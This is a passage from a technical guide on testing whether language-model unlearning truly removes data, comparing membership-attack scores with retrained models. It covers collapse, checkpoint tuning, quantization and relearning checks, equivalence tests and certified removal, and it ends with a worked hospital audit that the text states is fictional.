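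Approximate methods can expose more of the removed data than retraining does. *TRACE* recovers far more text after NPO or gradient ascent than after retraining, because these two methods concentrate their changes on the removed records. The gradient attack in FUMA and the refusal attack don't need the original model, so withdrawing it wouldn't stop them.

A developer who serves a model only through an interface can withdraw the old version, delete unneeded snapshots and restrict access to the rest. Withholding token probabilities also helps, although an attacker may already have saved the old model's outputs. A developer who has released the weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

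Hiding the removal inside a larger update offers little protection. Wu and colleagues added up to ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, and the attack became only slightly less accurate. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better, but with enough noise that the attacker gained almost nothing from the second version, the model performed barely better on the retain set than it had before fine-tuning.

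## Ruling out scores that match the reference for the wrong reason

An unlearned model can match the retrained model's attack AUC and still contain the forget set. Unlearning may have wrecked the model, the developer may have picked the one checkpoint that happened to match, or the information may be hidden and come back after a small change. The attack score is the same in all these cases as after a real removal, so a tester needs a separate check for each.

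### Collapsed models

A collapsed model can have an AUC near 0.5 by accident, as happened when Lee and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on MUSE's news articles. *GROM* (2026), which proposes a faster unlearning method, also ran gradient ascent on MUSE and found that it scored zero on questions about the retain set.

A collapsed model doesn't always have an AUC of 0.5, though. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, repeated the gradient ascent run on the news articles and got a PrivLeak of +40.4 instead of +5.2, again with zero on the retain set. On the scale used here, that is an AUC of 0.34. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found an even wider spread after 100 successive removals from the language model Yi-6B. At the highest learning rate, gradient ascent and training on random labels both cut accuracy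 to zero on the forget and retain sets, but the AUC was 0.26 after gradient ascent and 0.65 after random labels. The AUC of a ruined model can therefore suggest over-unlearning, success or under-unlearning.

To check whether a score matches the reference for the wrong reason, evaluators can test the same checkpoint on the retain set and on general tasks. The retain set alone is not enough, because many methods train on it during unlearning. For example, Zhang and colleagues' technique, SURE, makes larger changes to a few parts of the model. When they added it to gradient ascent with retain-set training in a test on the Harry Potter books, PrivLeak improved from −56.5 to −6.4, and the score on questions about the retain set rose from 44.2 to 49.3. But the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 6.7 to zero.

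A general test is useful only if the original model scores well above chance on it. The original model scored 28.7% on the MMLU exam questions and guessing would score 25%, so even a total collapse would have lowered the model's score by less than four points. The SURE model's score of 29.2% is therefore little evidence that unlearning left it undamaged.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, detect collapse by comparing the changes in loss caused by unlearning and by retraining. For any set of texts, their *targeted shift fraction* is

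(loss of unlearned model − loss of original model) / (rise in forget-set loss from retraining).

The denominator is the retrained model's loss on the forget set minus the original model's. These made-up losses show how the measure works:

| Model | Forget loss | Retain loss | Shift on forget set | Shift on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
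| Selectively unlearned | 2.36 | 2.04 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Collapsed | 9.00 | 9.00 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

A model passes if its shift is at least 0.5 on the forget set and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set. Gulati and Wunder also allow perplexity to rise by at most 10% on the retain set and on unseen text, which is a rise in loss of about 0.095 per token. The collapsed model fails both conditions. A model with a forget loss of 9.00 and a retain loss of 2.00 would pass both, because the shift on the forget set has no upper limit. To catch over-unlearning, the tester therefore still needs to check that the attack AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.

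A single checkpoint has to meet all the conditions. When Gulati and Wunder applied only the AUC condition, some checkpoints passed even though they had become much worse on the retain set. When they applied all the conditions, none of the settings they tried for three approximate methods passed.

### Tuning until the scores match

Gradient ascent tends to push the AUC from near 1 down past the reference score and towards 0. A developer who saves a checkpoint at every step can release the one closest to the reference, and some checkpoint will usually be close, whatever else the method has done to the model. This may be a sensible way to choose a checkpoint, and the rewinding step in SCRUB does something similar with the average loss. But a match chosen this way isn't evidence of removal, because the developer would have discarded any checkpoint that didn't match.

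Luck makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tries 27 settings that all have a true AUC of 0.60, the reference is 0.50, and each score has a standard error of 0.04. Each setting has a 3% chance of scoring 0.525 or lower. If the errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the 27 will. Scoring every setting on the same texts makes the errors more alike, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem.

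*Fresh examples* correct for luck. The developer can unlearn the whole forget set but use only half of it to choose a checkpoint. A tester then tests the model on the other half and new holdout texts. A model that scored 0.52 by luck will probably score closer to 0.60 on this second test.

If the chosen model has a true AUC of 0.5 on this attack but leaks in some other way, fresh examples won't reveal the leak. Detecting it requires a second attack that the developer did not use for tuning, and that attack should work differently from the first. Plain loss and Min-K% Prob are too closely related to check each other. A likelihood ratio for each record is a better second attack because it also catches errors that cancel out in an average.

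*A sealed reference* makes it harder for the developer to aim for the reference score. Someone else produces the retrained models and keeps their scores secret until the developer hands over a final model. The developer can still aim for chance (0.5), so sealing helps most when the forget and holdout sets differ enough to move the reference score away from it.

The tester should also set the pass mark in advance. Gulati and Wunder fixed their range of 0.45 to 0.55 after some exploratory runs but before the runs they report as confirmation. A setting passes only if every random seed passes on its own, so one lucky run isn't enough.

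In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues used forgetting scores both to choose each method's settings and to rank the methods. They left privacy scores out of the tuning, so those scores are cleaner evidence than the forgetting scores. They argue that tuning on the forget set is acceptable because unlearning targets one known set of examples, whereas ordinary machine learning has to work on new data. That is a good reason to keep refining a removal, but it doesn't make the final score independent. They leave open whether the scores used for selection must differ from those used for the final comparison.

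### Rounding the parameters

Even a working model that nobody tuned to the test may only be suppressing the information, and sometimes a different prompt is enough to bring it back. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested unlearned models that closely matched a retrained one on TOFU's forget-quality test. Adversarial prompts still drew out the supposedly removed facts in 73% to 84% of responses, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

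A more systematic check is to change the model slightly, in a way that adds no information about the forget set, and repeat the tests. *Quantization* is a convenient change because developers often do it anyway to save memory. It rounds each parameter to one of a small number of values, such as 16 for four bits or 256 for eight.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest parameter in a group is 200, so the allowed values are 25 apart with four bits and about 1.56 apart with eight. Suppose unlearning moved one parameter from 30 to 33. With four bits, both numbers round to 25, which erases the change. With eight bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the rest of the model, so coarse rounding can undo much of the unlearning.

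The table gives results for MUSE's news articles before and after four-bit rounding, with AUCs calculated from PrivLeak. "Knowledge" is the score on questions about the forget set.

| Model | PrivLeak before | PrivLeak after | AUC before | AUC after | Knowledge before | Knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | −99.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained | 0 | −2.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
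| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | +87.1 | −99.1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO with retain-set training | +107.2 | −99.8 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| NPO | +14.5 | −71.6 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0 | 25.4 |

(The paper prints a PrivLeak formula that divides by the unlearned model's AUC. Under that formula no score could exceed 100, so the results must follow MUSE's definition.)

After unlearning using NPO with retain-set training, the forget articles scored as less familiar than unseen ones in about 97% of pairs before rounding, but as more familiar in nearly every pair afterwards. The model had therefore kept most of its memory of the articles, even though its score before rounding was far below chance. Rounding doesn't produce this effect by itself, since the retrained model's score barely changed.

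Plain NPO had an AUC of 0.46 before rounding, fairly close to the retrained model's 0.53, but it could not answer any questions. Rounding brought back part of its knowledge of both the forget set and the retain set. A model can therefore collapse and still contain the information the developer meant to remove.

With the methods that protect the retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After four-bit rounding, they kept 83%. Eight-bit rounding made little difference, as the example suggests, and two more sophisticated four-bit methods gave about the same results as simple rounding.

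After rounding the model's weights, a tester should repeat the extraction and quiz tests as well as the attack, because the attack score can improve even as the unlearned knowledge returns. When gradient ascent and retain-set training were used to unlearn the Harry Potter books, four-bit rounding raised the knowledge score from 2.9 to 33.7 but moved PrivLeak from −56.5 to −35.2, closer to the ideal of zero.

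A model can also pass the rounding check because it is damaged. With SURE, the PrivLeak on the books changed only from −6.4 to −6.3 after rounding, but the same model scored zero on general-knowledge questions.

### Training the model again

Another check is to train the unlearned model a little more, which researchers call *relearning*. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used training text related to the forget set but without the answers they tested for. In one test, they had a model unlearn facts about TOFU's invented authors, then briefly trained it on questions about some of the authors' books. The model again named another book, *Le Petit Sultan*, which the new training text never mentioned, so the title must have come from information still in the model. Relearning worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning.

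*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with a similar sentence structure brings back more unlearned information than text on the same topic. A tester who tries only text on the same topic may therefore miss information that is easy to recover.

Xu and colleagues (ICML 2026) classify unlearning by what happens after relearning. They call forgetting *reversible* if relearning almost restores the original performance on the forget set, and *catastrophic* if unlearning also ruined performance on the retain set. Ideal forgetting is irreversible but not catastrophic.

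The next table shows some of their results for Yi-6B after 100 removals, followed by relearning on the forget set. The higher learning rate is six times the lower one. The original model had an AUC of 0.71, with 78.9% accuracy on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Method | Stage | AUC | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, lower rate | Unlearned | 0.51 | 51.0% | 52.3% |
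| | Relearned | 0.68 | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, lower rate | Unlearned | 0.23 | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| | Relearned | 0.68 | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, higher rate | Unlearned | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Relearned | 0.75 | 2.1% | 1.8% |

A tester who used chance as the target would have passed the NPO model at 0.51, but relearning restored its accuracy completely. Both gradient ascent models had collapsed, with similar AUCs well below chance, but relearning fully restored only one of them. The other could still do almost nothing, yet its AUC ended up higher than the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that relearning raises the probabilities of forget texts faster than those of retain texts, which can restore the gap between them without restoring the model's abilities.

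Before relearning, the two gradient ascent models did differ in how far their internal activations had moved. The average distance, on the measure's own scale, was about 12 for the model that later recovered and 133 for the one that didn't.

The AUC in this study compares the forget set with retain texts, not unseen ones, so 0.5 may not be the right reference for it. The models also relearned from the forget set itself, so some of the accuracy they regained was probably new learning. Two of the three models in the table did better on the forget set after relearning than the original model.

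Xu and colleagues found one apparent case of the ideal outcome, using a method that changes only the most influential parameters. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. But they did not let this model relearn from any of the forget set, and in their main experiments relearning from a tenth of it restored performance. Unlearning also lowered accuracy on the retain set by almost ten points.

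### How fast would a retrained model learn?

Any working model can learn the forget set from training on it, so recovery alone doesn't show that the information was still in the unlearned model. The tester has to give the retrained model the same training and compare the two. Suppose both models score 30 on a quiz about the forget set. After 50 training steps, the unlearned model scores 70 and the retrained model 45. Ordinary learning accounts for about 15 of the 40 points that the unlearned model gained, and the other 25 suggest that it had kept some of the information.

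In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to show that a model can match a retrained model's outputs without the unlearned knowledge having been removed. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, serving as the retrained model, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the outputs matched almost perfectly. An attack that uses only the outputs should give both models about the same score.

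When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model, trained from random parameters to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old parameters. They found the same pattern with models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly argue from theory that unlearned examples occupy different positions from unseen ones in a model's internal representation, so a failed membership attack doesn't prove forgetting.

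The experiment also suggests a remedy, training a new model to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues developed a version that needs less computation and partly randomises the unlearned model's parameters before this copying step. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the reference model. *UNO* (2025), which tests image generators, found that every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one on celebrity faces but less on handwritten digits. Slow relearning is welcome when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, but when the goal is privacy, it is another difference from a model that never saw the data. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) therefore reports how much more an image classifier recovers than a matched retrained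 one, and in some cases the difference was zero or negative.

### Which scores hold up?

Dorna and colleagues tested whether 12 common measures of forgetting are accurate and whether the measures' results hold up under these checks. They adjusted every measure so that a higher score means the model knows more of the forget set.

To test accuracy, they used the two pools of 30 TOFU models each on which ROUGE had scored 0.79. The models in one pool had seen the forget set's facts as the original questions, paraphrased answers or biographies. Some in the other pool had instead seen wrong answers or biographies of real celebrities. Each pool combined three versions of the data with five learning rates and two checkpoints. A measure's *faithfulness* is its AUC in separating the two pools.

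To measure *robustness*, they started with about 400 unlearned models. They dropped those that had lost more than 20% of their utility and those that still appeared to know the forget set according to the measure being tested. They then applied four-bit rounding or one pass of training on the forget set, and calculated

*Q* = score before rounding / score after rounding

*R* = retrained model's rise during relearning / unlearned model's rise during relearning,

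with both capped at 1. (The printed formula for *Q* has the two scores the other way round, which would reward a measure when the knowledge came back.) Robustness is the harmonic mean of *Q* and *R*. If rounding raises a score from 0.10 to 0.40, *Q* is 0.25. If relearning raises the retrained model's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, *R* is 0.4, and robustness is about 0.31.

The table shows six of the measures. Exact Memorization is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one.

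| Measure | Faithfulness | Rounding (*Q*) | Relearning (*R*) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Plain loss attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Min-K% Prob and Extraction Strength detect about equally well whether a model was trained on the facts, but a low Min-K% Prob score on an unlearned model is much less likely to stay low after rounding. For a single model, a *Q* of 0.48 would mean the score about doubled. The two attacks have the same results in every column, so one is a poor check on the other.

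The formula for *Q* may penalize attack scores too much because it treats zero as complete forgetting, while an AUC indicates complete forgetting at about 0.5. If rounding moved an over-unlearned model's AUC from 0.05 to 0.50, *Q* would be only 0.1, even though the new score could match a retrained model's. Some of the gap between the attacks and Extraction Strength may therefore come from over-unlearned models rather than from returning memories. Dorna and colleagues also tested rounding only on models unlearned at a low learning rate, where rounding has the most effect, and all the models were copies of one small language model.

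Extraction Strength can't replace an attack despite its high robustness, because it can't reveal over-unlearning. Its relearning score of 0.68 also means that some models with low Extraction Strength still relearned the forget set faster than the retrained model. The faithfulness test is limited too, because neither pool contained any unlearned models. A high faithfulness score shows that a measure can separate models that trained on the facts from models that didn't, but not that it can separate a suppressed memory from an absent one.

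An attack AUC that matches the reference is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of removal. The evidence is much stronger if the model still works, nobody used that score to choose the checkpoint, the match holds after rounding, and the model relearns the forget set no faster than a retrained model would.

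## A complete removal test, worked with numbers

The following audit is fictional, and so are all its numbers. A hospital has fine-tuned a language model on discharge letters and wants to know, before any patient asks, whether it could remove a letter. Four unlearning methods have each produced one candidate model, A to D. The hospital works through nine steps:

1. State the purpose of the removal and what an observer can access.
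2. Split the data before training.
3. Train several retrained models.
4. Fix the margins for passing.
5. Run the attacks and check that each model still works.
6. Test single records.
7. Look for removal signatures.
8. Change the models slightly and repeat the tests.
9. Report all the results.

It finishes the first four steps before scoring any unlearned model, so nobody can adjust the test to suit the result.

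### Setting up the comparison

The purpose is privacy, so an unlearned model has to behave like a retrained one. This rules out RWKU and WMDP, which measure only suppression, according to *Position* (2026). The paper notes that TOFU and MUSE do compare a model with a retrained one. The hospital assumes that an observer can query the released model and see token probabilities, but doesn't have its weights or the original model.

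The hospital picks 1,000 letters at random, each from a different patient, and divides them at random into 500 forget letters and 500 holdout letters. It has to do this before training, because afterwards every comparable letter may have been used in training. In a real request, patients decide for themselves whether to ask for removal, so the hospital would need closely matched letters or a SWAP test, which exchanges the two sets.

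Five models retrained with different random seeds have AUCs of 0.51, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.53, so the reference score is 0.52. The expected value for a random split is 0.5, but the standard error with 500 letters in each set is 0.018, so 0.52 is unremarkable. The hospital still uses 0.52 as its reference because every model is tested on the same letters, and any chance difference between the two sets affects all the scores. The original model scores 0.90, which shows that the attack can detect training on these letters.

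### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

Models C and D both score 0.53, which is 0.01 above the reference. The standard error of that gap is about 0.026, so an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of 0.70. This means that if the true gap were zero, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 70% of the time. The result does not show that these models are the same as retrained ones.

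But a test with little data rarely finds a difference. Suppose the hospital had used only 20 letters of each kind and a model had scored 0.72. The standard error of the gap and the p-value would both be about 0.13, so the result would be "no significant difference" despite this large leak. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one.

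With enough data the opposite problem appears, because an approximate method almost never matches retraining exactly. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) tested several methods for exact equality with retraining, and every approximate one failed. A useful test therefore has to check whether the difference from retraining is small enough.

### Two one-sided tests

*Equivalence testing* starts by assuming that the gap is too large. The hospital sets a margin of 0.05 and tests two hypotheses, one that the true gap is +0.05 or more and the other that it is −0.05 or less. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it has shown that the gap lies within the margin. This procedure, called *two one-sided tests* (TOST), gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

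If the hospital treats the two AUCs as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.018² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.026,

and the 90% interval is 0.01 ± 1.645 × 0.026, or about −0.03 to 0.053. The upper end is just outside the margin, so the hospital has not yet shown equivalence. It hasn't shown a difference either. The result is inconclusive, and the design made that likely: even a method with a true gap of zero would pass only about 23% of the time.

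The hospital can narrow the interval by using more letters, or by accounting for both models having scored the same ones. A letter that is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other, so an unlucky draw of letters moves both AUCs in the same direction, and its effect partly cancels out of the gap. If ρ is the correlation between the two AUCs' sampling errors, the standard error of the gap is 0.018 × √(2(1 − ρ)). The table assumes the observed gap stays at 0.01.

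| Letters in each set | Correlation | Standard error of the gap | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.026 | −0.033 to 0.053 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.018 | −0.020 to 0.040 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.018 | −0.020 to 0.040 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.013 | −0.011 to 0.031 | Yes |

Pairing can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* that, in tests for a difference between two AUCs, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the required sample by 68% when the scores are continuous. A tester doesn't need to know the correlation in advance, because *pROC*, a software package for comparing ROC curves, resamples the records 2,000 times, recalculates both AUCs each time and takes the standard deviation of their difference.

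This still leaves out the randomness of training. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* identifies the same gap in DeLong's method, a widely used formula for comparing two AUCs that treats the models as fixed and covers only the choice of test records. The hospital's resampling gives a standard error of 0.013. The five retrained AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.01, which contributes a standard error of 0.01 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.011. The combined standard error is √(0.013² + 0.011²), or 0.017. With so few retrained models, a cautious multiplier is 2.13 instead of 1.645. The interval for C and D is then −0.026 to 0.046, which is inside the margin.

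Scores from five models on the same 500 letters are not 2,500 independent results. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar error, treating overlapping cross-validation results as independent. Tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of about 19%, or 77% when researchers repeated the procedure 30 times. In an equivalence test, the same error makes the interval too narrow, so a model that leaks can pass.

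### Equivalence tests in unlearning research

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) found no earlier use of TOST for such claims in the unlearning literature. They tested whether SalUn, which updates only the parameters that seem to matter most for the forget set, does better than updating randomly selected parameters. After using each method to unlearn a class of images, they measured how often an attacker could still recognise the class from the model's internal features.

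On CIFAR-10, the two versions differed by 0.6 percentage points and were clearly equivalent within a margin of 5 points. On CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, they differed by 1.2 points, but the results varied so much between classes that the test was inconclusive (p = 0.08). Habbati and colleagues estimate that a conclusive test would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten.

The CIFAR-100 results also show that matching scores after unlearning and retraining mean little if the test is insensitive. The attacker recognised the class 25.5% of the time after both SalUn and retraining, but also 22.4% of the time with a network that had never been trained.

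A failed equivalence test is also easy to misread. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether NPO had returned fine-tuned language models to their state before fine-tuning, got p-values above 0.05 and concluded that equivalence was "rejected". In an equivalence test, a high p-value means only that equivalence remains unproven. One measure of plot similarity averaged 0.98 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after unlearning. That may well be a real difference, but showing it requires an ordinary difference test.

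### Choosing a margin

There is no general rule for choosing the margin. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends setting it in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter. Tomek and colleagues note that drug regulators accept a generic drug if the 90% interval for its average ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

Habbati and colleagues based their 5-point margin partly on the variation between random seeds, which was 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10. Seed variation indicates how small a difference a test can detect, but it is a poor guide to how large a difference patients should tolerate, because a more erratic training procedure would be allowed a wider margin.

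The hospital therefore calculates how many patients could be identified with an AUC gap of only 0.05. If an observer could identify a share *f* of the forget letters with certainty and the rest scored as they do under a retrained model, the AUC would rise from 0.52 by *f* × (1 − 0.52). A rise of 0.05 corresponds to an *f* of about 10%, or 50 patients. An AUC margin of this size can't protect individuals, so the hospital also requires that the attack flag at most 3% of the forget letters at a false-positive rate of 1%.

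It allows usefulness to fall at most 5 percentage points below that of the retrained models. Only a loss matters here, so one of the two one-sided tests is enough. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes this *non-inferiority* test for AUCs. A safety team removing hazardous knowledge could also use a one-sided test, setting only an upper limit on how much of that knowledge remains in the model.

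### What an (ε, δ) guarantee would add

A margin on the AUC limits one measurement. *Certified removal* limits every possible measurement at once. Let *P*(*S*) be the probability that training followed by unlearning produces a model in some set *S* of possible models, and *Q*(*S*) the probability that retraining does. A method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *S*,

*P*(*S*) ≤ e^ε *Q*(*S*) + δ and *Q*(*S*) ≤ e^ε *P*(*S*) + δ.

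If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. A larger ε lets the probabilities differ by a larger factor, and δ allows for rare exceptions.

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, used this definition to judge a competition with more than 1,100 teams. It sets a limit on any attacker who receives one model and has to guess whether it is unlearned or retrained. If FPR and FNR are the attacker's false-positive and false-negative rates, then

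FPR + e^ε FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FNR + e^ε FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding the two inequalities shows that, if both kinds of model are equally likely, the attacker is right at most (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1) of the time. With a negligible δ, this maximum is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99% for ε = 5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the second inequality limits the detection rate to e^ε percent, so the hospital's limit of 3% corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

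Tu and colleagues proved that an attacker guessing whether a record is from the forget set or the holdout set has an advantage of at most 2 − 4(1 − δ) / (e^ε + 1). This comes to 0.10 when ε = 0.1, but the formula sets no limit when ε is above about 1.1.

*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding limits for any score with a fixed range, such as an AUC measured on fixed records. If retrained models average 0.52 and δ is zero, an ε of 0.1 keeps the unlearned models' average between 0.47 and 0.57, which is close to the hospital's margin. An ε of 1 allows an average anywhere from 0.19 to 0.82. A method with a valid certificate at ε = 1 could therefore still produce an average AUC of 0.31.

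Polat and colleagues stress that agreement on one score doesn't establish that the distributions are close. The hospital also can't estimate ε from its five retrained models. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tried to tell pairs of unlearned models apart. Ten runs were too few for even an error-free attack to prove that ε was above zero.

Certificates are also hard to obtain for language models. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, prove theirs for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point, and note that common heuristics such as gradient ascent carry no guarantee. Neural networks' losses are not convex, so this proof does not cover them. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a method whose certificate assumes convexity and found that its ε was at least 142.5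 on an image classifier.

*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) avoids the convexity assumption by adding a penalty term when calculating the update and capping the overall size of the parameters during training. These changes limit how far the updated parameters can be from the retrained ones, and random noise added to every parameter then masks the remaining difference. If Δ is that limit, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 48Δ. In a model with a billion parameters, the noise would typically move the parameters a total distance of about 1.5 million Δ, which would ruin the model unless Δ were tiny.

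### Correcting for several attacks

The hospital runs four attacks: plain loss, Min-K% Prob, loss adjusted for how well the text compresses, and a classifier trained on the model's outputs. Whether the hospital has to correct for running several attacks depends on the claim.

Trying several attacks raises the chance of wrongly concluding that a model leaks, so the significance threshold needs a correction. If ten independent attacks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of attacks. With ten attacks, any one of them counts as evidence of a leak only if its p-value is below 0.005.

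A claim that a model matches on every attack needs no correction for multiple tests. If the true gap on one attack is outside the margin, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Running more attacks makes the claim harder to establish, provided the hospital reports them all.

Choosing the best of several models brings the problem back, as does choosing the best of many tuning settings. The hospital can use a stricter significance level for each model or retest the winner on fresh letters. *A Dunnett-Type Test and Its Sample Size Calculation* (Jung, 2024) corrects for comparing several AUCs with one control, but it tests for superiority, not equivalence.

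A tester may also want to report only the strongest attack. Triantafillou and colleagues did this for each record, trying many rules with one or two thresholds and keeping the rule that gave the highest ε. The tester should then score the chosen rule on fresh data, as when choosing a checkpoint.

### The verdict on each model

For the single-record test, the hospital uses U-LiRA, with 64 extra retrained models and 64 extra unlearned models for each method. It sets the threshold so that the attack flags 1% of the forget letters when a retrained model scores them.

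| Model | Attack AUC | Interval for the gap | Retain-set questions | General questions | Forget letters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | | 70% | 62% | |
| Retrained | 0.52 | | 69% | 62% | 1% |
| A | 0.31 | −0.246 to −0.174 | 68% | 61% | 58% |
| B | 0.51 | −0.046 to 0.026 | 4% | 25% | 96% |
| C | 0.53 | −0.026 to 0.046 | 68% | 61% | 12% |
| D | 0.53 | −0.026 to 0.046 | 68% | 61% | 1.4% |

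**Model A fails because of over-unlearning.** Its AUC is 0.31, so an observer who reverses the rule gets 0.69. A mismatch between the two sets of letters can't explain this, because retrained models score 0.52 on the same letters. The hospital could try an earlier checkpoint and test it on fresh letters. If the aim had been to suppress dangerous knowledge, an AUC of 0.31 would not by itself be a reason to reject the model.

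**Model B fails because it has collapsed.** Its AUC of 0.51 is equivalent to the reference's, but this is not evidence of removal, because the model can answer almost no questions about the retain set and scores at chance on the four-option general questions. U-LiRA flags nearly every letter because a broken model scores all text abnormally.

**Model C fails on individual records.** The attack flags 60 of the 500 letters, four times the limit. Of these, 31 look too familiar and 29 too unfamiliar, so the errors cancel out in the AUC. The competition produced a similar pattern. Methods with similar gaps in average accuracy got very different scores when Triantafillou and colleagues compared them record by record.

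**Model D passes.** The attack flags seven letters, and the upper 95% limit on the true rate is 2.6%, below the permitted 3%. Each question set has 1,000 questions, which is enough to rule out a loss of 5 points. Every interval for the other three attacks is also inside the margin.

Only D reaches the last checks. It refuses questions about the forget patients no more often than the retrained models do, and a classifier trained to tell its answers from theirs is right 51% of the time. After four-bit rounding, D's AUC is 0.54, and the retrained average is 0.53. The hospital then briefly trains D and a retrained model on half of the forget letters and tests both on the other half. D gains 9 points and the retrained model gains 8, so D shows no sign of relearning from hidden memory.

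The hospital can report that D matched retraining within an AUC margin of 0.05 on four attacks and that the single-record test stayed within its limit. Both results apply to an observer who has token probabilities but not the weights or an earlier version of the model. The hospital should also publish the results for A, B and C. The claim covers only these 500 letters. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that a developer can rely on an old evaluation for a new forget set only with strong evidence that the method's performance doesn't change unexpectedly.

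### From a pattern of scores to a claim

| Pattern | Possible causes | Next comparison | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's AUC is near 0.5 | Weak attack, mismatched sets or barely memorised records | Retrained model, then a stronger attack | None about removal |
| Unlearned AUC is well above the reference | Under-unlearning | Single records, to find which ones remain | The model still leaks |
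| Unlearned AUC is well below the reference, and the model works | Over-unlearning | Reversed attack on fresh records | Suppression, with removed records exposed |
| Unlearned and retrained AUCs are equally far below 0.5 | Forget and holdout sets differ | Better-matched holdout set or SWAP test | A match on this attack, if the interval fits the margin |
| AUC is below 0.5, with no retrained model | Over-unlearning, mismatched sets or undetectable training | Original model, then a small-scale retraining | None about removal |
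| AUC is near the reference, but the interval extends past the margin | Too few records or retrained models | Paired scores or more records | Inconclusive |
| AUC is within the margin, but the model is useless | Collapse | Earlier checkpoint | None about removal |
| AUC is within the margin, but single records fail | Opposite errors that cancel | Direction of each record's error | A match on average only |
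| Scores match until rounding or brief retraining | Suppressed memory | Retrained model after the same change | Suppression, not removal |
| Extraction rate is far below the reference | Collapse, refusals or strong suppression | Ordinary prompts and repeated sampling | Less copying under the prompts tested |
| Quiz score is well below chance | Unreadable answers, letter preference, wording clues or steering away | All option orders, then the lowest-ranked option | Low accuracy, not ignorance |
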